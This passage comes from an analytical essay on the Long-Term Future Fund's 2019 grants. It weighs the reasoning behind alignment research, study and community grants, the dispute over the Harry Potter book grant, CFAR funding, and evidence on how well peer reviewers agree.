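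Habryka also thought that low salaries in the field had left people with little in savings. When a job does not work out, they have to look for income straight away, when they should be learning what went wrong and trying other organisations. He had read only a little of McCaslin's research and said it was not the reason for the grant. If she asked for more money to work alone, he would want to know how she chose her research questions and how they related to forecasting AI progress. He mentioned her drafts and other researchers' praise in his one-paragraph explanation of her second grant, in November 2019, but did not address either point.

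The fund granted $36,982 to Sören Mindermann, who was about to start a PhD at Oxford on £15,000 a year. He wanted roughly twice that income, partly so that he could spend less time comparing prices and making slow journeys. Habryka thought that many people working on threats to humanity's survival were paid so little that they had to make wasteful choices like these.

Of the April grants he recommended, Habryka was least sure about the $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to study before starting a PhD in machine learning. He did not know Lummis well, had not looked closely at the favourable reviews Lummis had received, and had seen no clear evidence of how good Lummis's judgement was. He recommended the grant anyway, for reasons that had little to do with Lummis in particular. A student who goes straight into a conventional research group may end up making AI more capable, which Habryka generally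 thought was harmful. Some months of reading about safety beforehand might change what the student works on for years. Lummis could also help build a community of alignment researchers in Montreal. The grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much damage, so Habryka was comfortable with less checking.

The later study grants relied even more on other people's opinions. Habryka recommended $43,000 for Vojtěch Kovařík after a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute said Kovařík's internship there had gone well. He said he based the $10,000 for Joe Collman mostly on referrals and testimonials, along with his own trust in David Krueger, who would guide the work. For Stag Lynn's $23,000 grant, there was more evidence about Lynn himself, including a gold medal in Latvia's 2015 mathematical olympiad. Habryka believed that success in such competitions was among the best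 predictors of who would make progress on the core problems of AI safety, although he cited no data from safety research. Zhu thought Lynn's year would probably be very valuable but said he did not yet know what Lynn would work on.

Individual study grants like these are easy to defend because they are small and most people learn something in a year of reading. That defence applies to almost any bright applicant, so it is a much better reason for a fund to have a study budget than to choose Lummis or Lynn in particular.

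### Theory as a bet

The remaining research grants went to theorists. In his write-up for Skalse, Habryka's best guess was that clarifying concepts was the most important type of alignment research, and it was the type he most wanted to fund. His reasons for giving MIRI $50,000 in April explain why. He compared its aim to the achievements of Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, whose theories of computing and information helped people understand a huge range of machines. A comparable theory of intelligent agents might be necessary for building advanced AI safely. MIRI had already found a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. This surprised Habryka, who had doubted that such theoretical work could make any progress, although he was unsure how useful the result would be.

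Zhu recommended two theory grants in August for similar reasons. He thought Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's work on self-reference, which arises when a system reasons about itself, could help MIRI's research considerably, and he cited MIRI's offer of an internship in support. Alexander Siegenfeld worked on describing a system at several scales, as physicists can describe a gas by its pressure or by the motion of its molecules. His work built on that of his PhD adviser, Yaneer Bar-Yam. Benson-Tilsen also recommended Siegenfeld.

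In November, John Wentworth planned to keep checking his theory of abstraction against real systems. The main point in his favour was that he had been posting his ideas on the AI Alignment Forum, a public site for alignment research, where several leading researchers had responded in detail and mostly with approval. Anyone could read the posts and replies, so this was one of the easiest of the thirteen grants to assess from outside.

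Daniel Demski's application went into more technical detail than the others. He had attended several summer programmes for aspiring researchers, and people who had worked with him at MIRI spoke well of him. His joint paper would begin with an agent that has preferences among its actions in every world it might find itself in. If those preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a set of consistency conditions, they can be represented by a numerical score called a utility. The paper would then compare plans across all the possible worlds and discard any plan that another one beats in some world without doing worse in the rest. By the complete class theorem, a result from statistics, the remaining plans are roughly those of an agent that assigns probabilities to the worlds and maximises its expected utility. The argument therefore derives the probabilities rather than assuming them.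 Demski thought the theorem would allow the paper to drop at least one of the axioms.

Whether work like this deserved the money depends heavily on where one expects progress in alignment to come from. Someone who expects it to come from experiments on real AI systems could agree with everything Habryka wrote about Demski's ability and still think the grant was a poor use of $30,000. The recommendations the managers received from MIRI researchers do little to settle this disagreement, because those researchers already believed in theoretical work.

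### Rare successes, missing proof and odd appearances

The managers accepted that many of these projects would fail. Their general argument was for a form of hits-based giving, in which a funder expects most grants to achieve little and relies on a few large successes to make up for the rest.

Backing people on the fund managers' own judgement makes sense if the value of projects is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few of them produce much of the total. In his reasons for the MIRI grant, Habryka wrote that he expected this of causes, individuals and projects, and guessed that the distribution was log-normal, so that the logarithm of a project's value follows a bell curve. The share of value that the best projects produce then depends on the spread. If the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the best 1% of projects produce about 9% of the total value. If the standard deviation is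 2, they produce about 37%, and the mean value is about seven times the median. Habryka did not estimate the spread, and nobody had the data on past alignment grants needed to estimate it.

He also used the argument for a different purpose, to suggest that if a few organisations are far better than the rest, a funder should perhaps keep giving to its favourite well past the usual point of diminishing returns. That supports giving MIRI more money, which would have left less for unknown individuals. The doubts he raised next better support small grants to many people. He had trouble telling which projects were the exceptional ones, and a funder that cannot tell should try many things to find out. He also worried that too much money might make an organisation grow too fast or lose focus.

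Skill at choosing projects matters a great deal. A fund that picked thirteen at random would have about a 12% chance of including one of the best 1%. Managers skilled enough to double the chance on each pick would raise that to about 23%. So even quite skilled managers could easily make thirteen grants without a great success, and a donor would have trouble telling from those grants whether the managers were skilled.

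In the discussion of the April grants, Habryka also wrote that grantmakers should support whatever they think will be most effective, even if some of their evidence is hard to pass on. They should then work hard to explain what they can and look for counterarguments. A funder who insists on public proof will tend to back researchers only after they have made their reputations, when other funders can see the same proof. Larks, the reviewer of AI safety organisations, argued that donors can assess large organisations for themselves, and that many give to a fund to reach small projects they could not find on their own. He therefore saw grants to large organisations as a mild tax on these donors. Habryka found this reasonably compelling, though it was not his main reason for preferring small projects.

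The third part of the case is about appearances. After a commenter ridiculed several of the April community grants, another reader replied that when a list looks absurd from outside, the managers should be very sure of their reasoning before they go ahead. Habryka answered that weirdness was a poor guide to whether a project would do good or harm, but he was confident that no other single factor did more to decide whether a major effective altruist funder would support it. If he was right on both counts, the fund could find good projects among the odd-looking ones that other funders had rejected for a bad reason.

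Habryka gave no data for either claim. The other reader fairly replied that a sense of weirdness protects people from cults and manipulators when they cannot say exactly what is wrong. But that protection matters most when a project gathers people or asks for their trust. A researcher studying self-reference alone may waste the money but is unlikely to harm people in this way. Habryka's argument about weirdness is therefore stronger for most of the alignment grants than for the community grants that prompted it.

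### What $30,000 has to achieve

Each grant was small, which helps the managers' case because a smaller grant needs a lower chance of success to break even for the same payoff. The break-even chance is the cost of the grant divided by the value of a success. The table calculates it for three illustrative values of a success. The last column adds a 5% risk that the grant does $200,000 worth of harm, for instance by leading other researchers into a dead end. This raises the expected cost from $30,000 to $40,000.

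| Assumed value of a success | Break-even chance | Break-even chance with the risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 10% | 13.3% |
| $3 million | 1% | 1.3% |
| $30 million | 0.1% | 0.13% |

On the middle assumption, one success among the thirteen grants would repay their total cost of $326,000 about nine times over. Given what the managers believed about the danger, a real advance in alignment could plausibly be worth $3 million, or far more, so a long list of failures would not by itself show that they had chosen badly.

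However, nobody could measure the inputs. The value of a success depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and on how much one theorist's work would reduce that likelihood. The relevant chance of success is only what the grant adds, so it shrinks if the person would have done the research anyway. The estimate of harm is a guess. The break-even chances also depend on what else the money could do. If the fund's next-best grant returns $3 of value for every dollar, they triple when the risk of harm is ignored and become two and a half times as high when it is included.

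A bigger problem is that the calculation barely distinguishes one applicant from another. If you assume a large enough success, you can justify almost any $30,000 grant, including one to an applicant the managers turned down. The calculation supports having a fund that makes small bets on research, but a donor still has to trust Zhu that Kunapuli was a good bet.

### Reasons that outsiders cannot check

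The obvious objection is that when a manager writes that a researcher is promising and that conversations with the researcher are instructive, a donor has no way to show that the manager is wrong. Somebody who was simply too impressed by clever friends could write the same words, and a failed grant would not settle the matter, since the managers expected most grants to fail.

The managers had a partial answer to this objection, because many of their reasons rested on work that anyone could read, such as Turner's reviews, Skalse's paper and Wentworth's posts. Habryka also admitted things that someone who only wanted to sell the grants to donors would have left out. He said that he doubted Turner's research, had barely read McCaslin's and hardly knew Lummis.

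It is less clear how donors should use these admissions. In August Habryka warned readers not to add up his criticisms, because his overall opinion of the grants was very favourable. He said he could choose only among applicants and often had ideas for projects he would have preferred. Many of the grants he recommended were among the few available of a type he considered important, and they had to pass only "a moderate bar for quality". That is a reasonable way to run a fund, but it means readers cannot tell from his stated doubts how close he came to refusing a grant. A rough score or probability for each grant, even a mostly intuitive one, would have helped, because readers could have compared it with the results later.

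The objection is stronger against Zhu's three April write-ups, because he stated no doubts about any of the three researchers. The November paragraphs on Wentworth, Demski, Kovařík and Collman also contain no reservations, only praise from other researchers, most of whom are unnamed. Habryka said the managers had run out of time to write at their usual length.

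## The donors' case for stricter evidence, and the dispute over community grants

Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund give up any say over their money, and if they dislike the managers' choices, they can only stop giving. They have to judge those choices mostly by the managers' published reasons. After Habryka posted the April 2019 recommendations on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers complained that some of the reasons fell short of what CEA had led donors to expect.

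A commenter named Morgan made the fullest case for stricter evidence. CEA presented effective altruism as the use of "evidence and careful analysis" to find the best causes, and it advertised EA Funds as a way to get the most out of a donation. Morgan accepted that the fund would take risks and that some good projects have no data behind them, but thought the managers should then offer especially strong reasoning and explain why a grant is better than other ways of spending the same money. This is a modest demand, since even a fund that makes risky grants should give its donors some idea of how likely they are to succeed.

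Morgan also worried about newcomers. Someone who has just heard that effective altruists look for the best uses of money might reasonably doubt the rest of what they have heard when they see a $28,000 grant for Harry Potter fan fiction. That would hurt every charity that raises money from the movement. If six people each decided not to give $5,000, good causes would lose more than the whole grant. But nobody showed that any donor had left, and some readers wrote that the detailed reasons for the grants had improved their opinion of the fund.

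Habryka told Morgan that his reasons should satisfy someone who knew about community building, but not necessarily "a completely independent observer". They disagreed, then, about who the reasons had to persuade. It is hard to avoid relying on people who know the subject when judging alignment theory, but less obvious what an intelligent outsider would be missing when judging a plan to give novels to teenagers.

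Most of the argument was about community grants. The five discussed below came to $267,000, or 29% of what the managers recommended in April, and none was for alignment research. Readers said very little about the five alignment grants (one critic gave Kunapuli a single sceptical sentence), even though Zhu's short write-ups gave them much less to check. The write-up for the novel was among Habryka's three longest. Far more people can form an opinion about giving away books than about safe exploration in ecosystems.

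### A novel for olympiad students

Mikhail Yagudin, of EA Russia, asked for $28,000 to give printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to students at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) in Kyiv, with about 200 students, and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in St Petersburg, with about 450. The novel is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and follows a Harry who investigates magic as a scientist would. It is about 2,000 pages long and free to read online.

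Habryka's argument for the grant had three steps.

1. Reading the novel does people good. Habryka wrote that a substantial number of the best people in his community had joined because of it, including some of the April grantees and some of the fund's managers. He thought it taught scientific thinking unusually well, because readers follow characters who form a hypothesis, test it and give it up when it fails. Real results from psychology and genetics shape the plot, and a careful reader can work out the ending in advance. Some of the characters also care deeply about humanity's future and act on it.
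2. Olympiad students are the right readers. The competitions select strongly for intelligence, and the students have not yet chosen a university or a career. At SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, Habryka had found such students altruistic and ambitious.
3. The team can deliver the books. Habryka called this the weakest part of the argument, since he did not know Yagudin and had no strong recommendation for him. He was reassured that Yagudin was working with SPARC and with the people behind a successful Russian printing of the novel, and that little could go badly wrong.

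The first step has a problem that Habryka did not discuss. He asked how many community members had read the novel, but the grant depends on how many readers go on to join. By his own account, the novel had hundreds of thousands of readers. If it had 300,000 and brought 100 of them into work on the long-term future, a fund manager in Berkeley would readily notice those 100 people, but they would be only one reader in 3,000. Olympiad students might well respond more often than ordinary readers, but managers who owe their own careers to a book are likely to overestimate its effect on others.

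The second step is stronger, although Habryka was wrong to say that all the recipients counted as medallists. He first wrote of olympiad winners, then clarified that all 650 participants would get the books. Only about half of the contestants at an IMO win a medal, and about one in twelve wins gold. In the discussion, a commenter cited a 2018 paper by Agarwal and Gaule, which found that IMO gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the top ten American mathematics departments. That finding applies to a small minority of the students who would receive the novel. Their existing ability is a reason to want to influence them, but it isn't evidence that this book would.

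### Forty-three dollars a set

At $28,000 for 650 sets, each set of four hardback volumes would cost about $43. A reader thought this was a lot. Yagudin replied that it was an upper limit, that he now expected the EGMO sets to cost $34 to $40, and that the larger IMO order should be cheaper still. At $34 to $40 each, all 650 sets would cost $22,100 to $26,000.

Other readers suggested giving less. CFAR already handed out a booklet of the opening chapters at its workshops, and a student who liked it could finish the novel online. One reader estimated that the full set weighed about two kilograms and said they would find it a nuisance to receive. Another worried that its size would put off people who might have tried a booklet. Habryka thought a good first impression on a top student was easily worth $50, and that the full set would make a much better one for about $30 extra. He had lent his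 own printed copy to at least five people and thought perhaps one of them would have read the novel if given only a link or a booklet. He considered the choice fairly close. Yagudin said he would take the suggestions into account for the IMO, since there was no time to experiment at EGMO.

The table shows the cost of each extra person who takes up work on the long-term future. This cost depends less on the price of a set than on how many students read the novel because of the gift and how many of those readers take up such work because of it, so the table varies both of these assumptions.

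| Students who read it because of the gift | Cost per person if 1 reader in 1,000 changes course | Cost per person if 1 reader in 100 changes course |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (65 students) | $431,000 | $43,100 |
| 25% (about 160 students) | $172,000 | $17,200 |
| 50% (325 students) | $86,000 | $8,600 |

For comparison, the fund was paying several researchers $30,000 each. The books could be an excellent purchase if one reader in 100 changed course, but they would be an expensive way to recruit if only one in 1,000 did. Habryka also hoped for benefits that the table leaves out, such as students who think more clearly afterwards. Neither he nor his critics had any evidence about which column was more accurate, and this lack of evidence supports Morgan's complaint more than anything Morgan said about the novel itself.

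### Morgan's objections and the replies

Morgan asked why the fund would give students a novel that hardly mentions effective altruism when *Doing Good Better* and *The Life You Can Save* introduce the subject directly and cost much less. Morgan added that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. Yagudin answered that the olympiads would not have accepted those books as prizes. The organisers he had contacted had read the novel, and he thought this was an important reason they were willing to give out anything at all. Students would also get a leaflet about SPARC and its European counterpart, so that anyone who enjoyed the novel could follow up.

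Habryka added that recruitment was the wrong aim. He thought it would be dishonourable to try to talk schoolchildren into joining a movement, and that helping them to think well about the long-term future mattered more than whether they joined. Another commenter, Jan, made the same point and preferred the novel because it does not ask its readers to join anything. This is a good answer to the suggestion of Singer's talk, but it differs from the case Yagudin had made to the fund, which was that the books would let effective altruist or rationalist groups make first contact with 650 gifted students. If the aim is better thinking, the natural comparison is with other books about thinking, but nobody made it. Nobody directly answered Morgan's main question either, which was whether $28,000 could do more good somewhere other than an olympiad.

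Morgan doubted that people who had just competed in a mathematical olympiad needed lessons in reasoning. Ben Pace, who worked with Habryka on LessWrong, replied that skill at mathematics is different from good judgement about important questions. At Oxford he had known many students who could do the calculations but could not apply them or explain what they had done. Habryka agreed, having taken part in SPARC sessions that tried to teach olympiad winners these skills. They are probably right that the gap exists, but that does not show that a novel closes it. Pace considered the grant one of the safest on the list. He was not neutral, though. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's account of the following round, he had helped Habryka write the April reasons.

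Morgan also believed that EA Russia had promised the books before it had the money, and asked what would happen to the money it had planned to use. This was a misunderstanding, as Yagudin had made no promise and had only asked the organisers whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor.

Other readers worried about reputation, because people who think the novel is badly written, or who look down on fan fiction, might also come to dislike whoever gave it to them. Habryka answered that the books would not mention effective altruism and that many olympiad students had already heard of the novel. At worst, he expected a few students to dislike it or CFAR. His answer mostly deals with the risk, but it also weakens his case for the benefit. If the novel was already well known at olympiads, many of the students most likely to love it had probably read it for free.

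One commenter thought publishing the grant was the danger, and wrote that the fund should make such grants privately or not at all. The predicted bad publicity did follow. Someone on r/SneerClub, a forum for mocking rationalists, started a thread called *Let's use $30,000 dollars to give away (already freely available) Harry Potter*. But if the fund had kept the grant private, donors would have lost what little information they had to judge it by. Anyone who accepts Morgan's argument has to accept some ridicule as well.

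### Burnout, videos and conversations

The managers recommended $20,000 for a former CFAR instructor who wanted to spend a year on ways to prevent burnout and help people keep their commitments. The applicant planned sessions with individuals and organisations, followed by reports on whether clients thought they had improved. The plan also included talks or writing, and workshops with feedback forms. Habryka did not know the applicant's work well enough to judge it, so he relied on people he trusted, including Zhu. He thought clients should eventually pay for the service, and that he would be unlikely to support a second grant without an exciting new direction.

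A reader who had no objection to the novel objected to this grant. The reader argued that an applicant with two years in the field should have more to show than a newcomer. The planned outputs looked like things CFAR already did, and the reader asked why a former employee would do them better. The reader also said that organisations had a history of giving money to members of the Bay Area community on easier terms, as "essentially sinecures". The reader gave no examples, and the charge is difficult to prove or disprove from a write-up that rests on the opinions of mutual acquaintances. Habryka could have made the charge less plausible by asking two or three organisations whether they wanted the sessions, since he already regarded their willingness to pay as the real test.

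Others agreed that people between jobs in the field needed support but wanted it to come from elsewhere. One suggestion was the EA Hotel in Blackpool, where people working on effective altruist projects could live almost for free. A commenter put its cost at about $7,500 per person per year, so $20,000 would have housed one person for about two years and eight months.

The $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's alignment videos was much easier to defend. Habryka reported that videos on Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000 views, and that his videos for Computerphile, a popular computing channel, often passed 100,000. Miles presented alignment as a set of hard technical problems, avoided politicizing it, and consulted researchers about which ideas needed explaining. Habryka knew of nobody else in the field working full-time on video.

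An anonymous commenter called the videos unsuccessful without saying by what measure. Another critic asked why MIRI or the fund could not make videos itself for less. A CEA employee, speaking personally, replied that few people can write a good script and explain things well on camera, and that Miles already had an audience. Another reader had been thinking of supporting him directly and was pleased that the fund had done so. View counts don't measure how many viewers became researchers, but any donor could watch a video and judge whether it was clear and accurate. Habryka supplied this evidence in one sentence, and it is the kind Morgan wanted.

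Outsiders could not see most of the evidence for Eli Tyre's $30,000 grant. Tyre did many small jobs that nobody had arranged to pay for. He ran workshops on Double Crux, a method in which two people who disagree look for a fact that would change both their minds, and he studied birth order among mathematicians. Habryka had also heard very good things about a three-day conversation Tyre helped run between the researchers Eric Drexler and Scott Garrabrant. The grant would let Tyre hire contractors and pay other people for their help, but Habryka did not name a specific project it would fund.

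The anonymous commenter described this as money for somebody's friend who was good at "Facilitating conversations". Tyre joined the discussion to correct the account of his role, naming three other people who had run the conversation with him. When a reader asked for an account of what such work involves, he said there wasn't really one yet. He listed some of the skills, such as noticing when two people are talking past each other and translating one person's terms into another's. He also said researchers had found his help useful. They may well have, but a short statement from Drexler or Garrabrant would have been better evidence for a donor than Habryka's remark that Tyre had exceptional judgement.

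### $150,000 for an organisation in doubt

CFAR received the largest grant of the round, which was unrestricted, and Habryka himself made most of the arguments against it. CFAR's founders and many of its early staff had left or were much less involved, and he expected organisations to get a lot worse when that happens. He thought its introductory workshops had done most of the good, by spreading habits of careful argument and drawing people into the field. But the current staff seemed to find the workshops unexciting, and seemed more interested in personal productivity than in working out what is true, which was what Habryka valued. He disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee, because CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong, and said this did not stop him from criticising it.

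Habryka recommended the grant mainly because of timing. CFAR had cancelled its autumn fundraiser while it investigated mistakes it had made over a panel for handling community disputes. He thought this was the right decision, but it had left CFAR short of money, and without a grant it might soon have to lay off a significant part of its staff. A team that has broken up is hard to put back together, whereas a fund can always withdraw its support later. He wanted to keep CFAR going until the next round, by which time he planned to have talked to most of its staff.

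One critic said the fund should insist that CFAR have a smaller staff and should restrict how it used the money. Another reader asked whether a smaller grant might push CFAR towards relying on workshop fees. A CFAR donor disagreed, arguing that free workshops were a way to reach influential AI researchers who would never pay for one. Habryka was reluctant to attach conditions. He argued that outsiders often misjudge what an organisation can easily change, and that conditions give a grantee a reason to do the minimum and hide the rest.

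The argument from timing is sound, but it justifies only as much money as CFAR needed to reach the next round. Habryka wrote that $150,000 seemed enough to avoid drastic action until then, but he didn't give CFAR's monthly costs or reserves, which would have let any donor check the size of the grant.

### CEA's decisions, and what happened to the books

When Habryka published the list, he guessed that one or two grants would prove impractical for CEA to make. CEA did not pay for two of the 23, the burnout project and the books, but it did not say that either was a bad idea.

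EA Funds reports that the burnout request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, but does not say which ones. A charity that pays an individual must generally be able to show that the payment serves a charitable purpose and does not just benefit that person. The applicant submitted a revised version in the next round, and the managers recommended it again. This time CEA refused because it considered the project outside the scope of what the fund had supported before. A private donor who knew about the application then funded the project.

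It is unclear where CEA drew this line. In the same August round, it paid $23,000 for Lynette Bye to coach effective altruists on productivity, which sounds similar to the burnout project. The revised application may have differed in ways that explain the decision, but EA Funds did not describe it. When Habryka introduced the November grants, he said that discussing the fund's scope had taken up some of the managers' time.

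CEA was still deciding whether to approve the grant for the books when another private donor offered to pay for them, so CEA neither approved nor refused the grant. The critics therefore cannot fairly count the outcome as a win.

It is unclear whether the students ever got the novel. There seems to be no public account of anyone handing out the books at either olympiad or trying to measure their effect. The pandemic also disrupted the second half of the plan, because the 2020 IMO took place remotely. In IMO 2020's *Important information about the winners of the Mariam Mirzakhani awards!* (2020), the organisers told the winners of one award that their prize, a commemorative book about St Petersburg, would come by post, but posting four heavy volumes to every contestant would have been a much larger job.

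Habryka had said he wanted to see how this grant turned out before buying books for other competitions. A rough measurement would have taken little effort. Yagudin could have printed a separate web address in the leaflet and counted the visits, or SPARC could have asked its applicants whether they had received the novel at an olympiad. Even a few dozen answers would have helped to choose between the columns of the table above.

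### What donors had been told

Morgan complained that the book grant was a poor use of money and that donors had not been told the fund made grants like it. These complaints need separate answers, because a grant's quality doesn't depend on whether donors expected it. Critics of the CFAR grant, for example, thought it was unwise, but no donor could have been surprised to see the fund support CFAR again.

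On the second complaint, CEA had given donors two different messages. Vaughan's launch post had offered them unusual and risky projects. Habryka pointed out that the fund's page listed reasons not to donate, beginning with the managers' interest in early-stage projects, which might have no proven method or long record. But CEA's *Introduction to Effective Altruism* recommended EA Funds as the standard place to give. Donors who followed that recommendation could easily have missed the fair warning that the fund's page gave to careful readers.

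When Habryka asked for clarification, Morgan narrowed the complaint, saying that CEA could keep recommending risky funds as long as the risk was clear to newcomers. Habryka guessed that most donors wanted the managers to take risks, though he was not confident of it, and offered to suggest new wording for the fund's page if Morgan would propose some. This part of the dispute was easy to settle, because the introduction needed only a clearer sentence, whether or not the novel does anyone any good.

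Some donors may also have been surprised by how much community work the fund supported, since EA Funds had a separate Meta Fund for building the movement. Habryka replied that it is hard to affect the distant future directly, so many good projects work by bringing people in and building institutions. He thought it useful for two sets of managers to look at the same applications, because one would catch what the other missed. This is a sensible way to find good projects, but it also means that choosing this fund over the Meta Fund made less difference to what a donor supported than it appeared.

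A few critics objected to things the fund had never hidden. One asked "What happened to saving lives?" and wanted less money for AI risk and more for "actual charity". The CEA employee who had defended Miles's grant answered that work on AI risk was one of the fund's explicit purposes. Anyone who disagreed with that purpose had good reason to give to another fund, but had not been misled.

The two private donors avoided the second complaint because they chose a particular project and risked their own money. Nobody could say that people who expected something safer had paid for the books or the burnout work. Whether the books were worth $28,000 is as uncertain as it was when Yagudin applied.

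## The case for review by specialists

Morgan wanted the fund managers to give better reasons, while Seth Baum thought other people should do some of the judging. Baum runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research group that studies nuclear war and other threats to civilisation. GCRI applied unsuccessfully to the fund in the April 2019 round. In the discussion of that round, Baum suggested peer review, a common practice in the sciences in which a funder sends each proposal to specialists in its subject before making a decision.

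### GCRI and its audience

Habryka's comments on GCRI's application were mostly friendly, and he supported the grant, though not strongly. Neither he nor any other manager had read GCRI's papers before it applied. He then read about six and was pleasantly surprised, especially by a model of the probability of nuclear war that analyses past close calls. His main doubt was about the papers' audience. Since the managers had never come across them, he guessed that GCRI was writing mainly for policymakers, and he was not excited about approaching policymakers while the field's understanding was still so limited. He added that policy was not his area and that he held these opinions only weakly.

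Another possible reason none of the managers had read the papers is that they didn't know this part of the field very well. Baum did not say this directly, but he observed that people who do no policy work tend to be less comfortable with it than people who do. He said GCRI also wrote for other risk researchers, scholars in neighbouring subjects and companies working on AI. The nuclear paper addressed policymakers partly because its sponsor had asked for that. Much of GCRI's policy work was research, which is reasonable to fund when nobody is sure what to tell governments.

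Baum thought it might sometimes be worth letting applicants answer doubts before a decision, because GCRI could have explained its audience in the proposal if it had known that this would matter. He also thought a handful of managers could not be expected to know every subject they might fund, so he suggested that they use outside reviewers and volunteered to be one.

Habryka replied that he was only one of five voting members, and that he had the most time to write, not the most knowledge of policy. He already favoured the grant, so he thought it would have been more useful for Baum to address the other managers' doubts. He saw publishing his comments as part of the exchange Baum was asking for, because the managers could consider the replies in the next round. He agreed that funders struggle to judge work that crosses disciplines. He did not say whether the fund would try outside reviewers.

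The answer was courteous but gave Baum little of what he had asked for. The next round did not pay out until 31 August, and a small research group may not be able to wait that long. More importantly, Baum could see only the doubts of a manager who supported him. A chance to reply was of little use to him when he could not see the objections that decided the matter.

They also disagreed about GCRI's broader papers. Baum named three that he thought dealt with fundamental questions. Habryka had read two of them and found them harder to read, and less good, than existing work on the subject. In his 2018 review, Larks had thought that one of those two, about civilisation's possible long-term paths, might well become the standard reference on its topic. Habryka and Larks both knew the field, so a fund that had asked only one of them would have got a misleadingly clear answer.

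Later that year, the managers did something closer to what Baum had suggested. Habryka reports that they contacted several biosecurity researchers before giving Kyle Fish $30,000 to survey technical projects in that field, and that the researchers strongly supported both the project and Fish. But the managers picked advisers they already trusted, and did not publish the advisers' names or comments.

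In another discussion, someone asked who would count as a specialist, since no university offers a PhD in safeguarding the long-term future. The answer was to match reviewers to the project, so that ethicists review proposals in ethics and people who work on a particular kind of AI system review proposals about it. This works well for biosecurity but is harder for alignment theory, where a proposal may use the mathematics of one field to answer a question that only researchers in another field study.

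### Would academics have turned the theorists down?

Defenders of the fund could naturally argue that academic review would have rejected its conceptual grants, so this kind of research needs a funder that works differently. Nobody can check this directly, because no research council reviewed the proposals. The best available test is to compare the proposals with what councils usually want.

Rules vary by council and scheme, but for a research project a council typically wants an eligible institution to receive the money, some early results, a method that reviewers can assess, and publications that show the applicant can finish a piece of research. The table applies these requirements to four of the alignment grants. It relies on the managers' published reasons and the passages they quoted from applications, so the full applications may meet the requirements better than the table suggests.

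| Grantee | Eligible institution | Early results | Defined method | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Yes, as a PhD student | Yes, his method for limiting side effects | Partly | Papers planned for his thesis |
| Siegenfeld | Yes, as a PhD student at MIT | None mentioned | Partly, building on his adviser's work | One paper planned |
| Demski | None mentioned | A rough draft of a joint paper | Yes, step by step | None mentioned |
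| Girardo | None mentioned | None mentioned | No, only the fields he would draw on | None mentioned |

Girardo would almost certainly have failed a review by specialists, but Turner might well have passed, at least with reviewers who worked on reinforcement learning, because he had a specific method they could test. A doctoral student usually needs a supervisor to apply for a project grant, but that is a minor obstacle compared with having no university.

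A council would probably have refused to consider Demski's application because he had no institution behind it. That rule concerns who may hold the money and has nothing to do with what a specialist would have thought of his argument. The fund could have asked a decision theorist to check whether the complete class theorem allowed Demski to drop an axiom, and it could have done so without requiring him to find a university first.

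Siegenfeld would have had the opposite problem. He was affiliated with an institution, and physicists could have judged his mathematics, but they might have seen no reason to think it would make AI safer. MIRI's researchers were better placed to judge whether it would, but they were going to evaluate his paper only after the fund had paid him.

The study grants are better compared with the scholarships and fellowships that academic funders give, which depend less on a finished plan. Kovařík's year of visits to research groups was close to an ordinary postdoctoral fellowship. Lynn had no settled project and would have been much harder for an academic funder to support. Zhu argued in the Long-Term Future Fund's write-up that Lynn would contribute more by developing his skills than by finishing his undergraduate degree, but few scholarship committees would fund a student on that basis.

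Universities had already judged Turner, Siegenfeld and several grantees outside the alignment class able to do research, but had not reviewed the projects the fund paid for.

The claim is plausible for Girardo and doubtful for Turner. For Demski, it rests on confusing a rule about institutions with a judgement about research. It is a good argument against copying a research council's application form, but a much weaker one against asking a specialist to read a proposal.

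### How much reviewers agree

A rejection from academic reviewers would also have been weaker evidence against a proposal than it seems, because reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) imitated the review process at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They had 43 reviewers assess applications from a set of 25, and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. An application's outcome depended more on which reviewers it got than on what it proposed. However, the applications were all fairly good ones that NIH had gone on to fund, and agreeing on how to rank good proposals is harder than separating good ones from bad.

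In September 2026, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues published *Why do reviewers disagree?*, a much larger study. They collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, removed incomplete and unusable records, and analysed the remaining 89,284, which covered 24,690 applications. They fixed their predictions and methods and had them approved before the analysis, a format that the fund paid Chris Chambers to promote in August 2019. Only four of their 15 predictions were right.

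On a scale from 1 to 7, reviewers' scores differed from the mean score for the same application by an average of 0.57 points. Most applications get similar scores, so small differences can easily change which ones get money. Hesselberg and colleagues therefore also calculated reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review, it was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. A common standard for good reliability is 0.75.

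Averaging several reviews helps, because some of the reviewers' errors cancel out. If r is the reliability of one review, the reliability of the average of k independent reviews is:

k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

At the Research Council of Norway, by far the largest of the four funders, r was 0.23. The table uses this figure to estimate what would happen if two separate panels each chose the best fifth of the same applications. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

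| Reviews per application | Reliability of the average | Share of one panel's choices that the other would also make |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 30% |
| 3.5 (the council's actual average) | 0.50 | 44% |
| 11 | 0.77 | 62% |

If both panels chose at random, they would agree on 20%. Ordinary peer review therefore does better than chance, but a second panel would replace more than half of the first panel's choices. The four funders would need eight to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75.

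Reviewers agree more closely at some funders. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (2015), a study of a large European Union programme, found high agreement among its expert reviewers, both before and after they discussed a proposal. This may be partly because the applications were generally good. Reviewers who give nearly every application a high score will have similar scores even if they disagree on the ranking. For much the same reason, the lowest reliability in Norway, 0.18, was at the funder whose reviewers' scores were closest together.

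### Whether expertise helps

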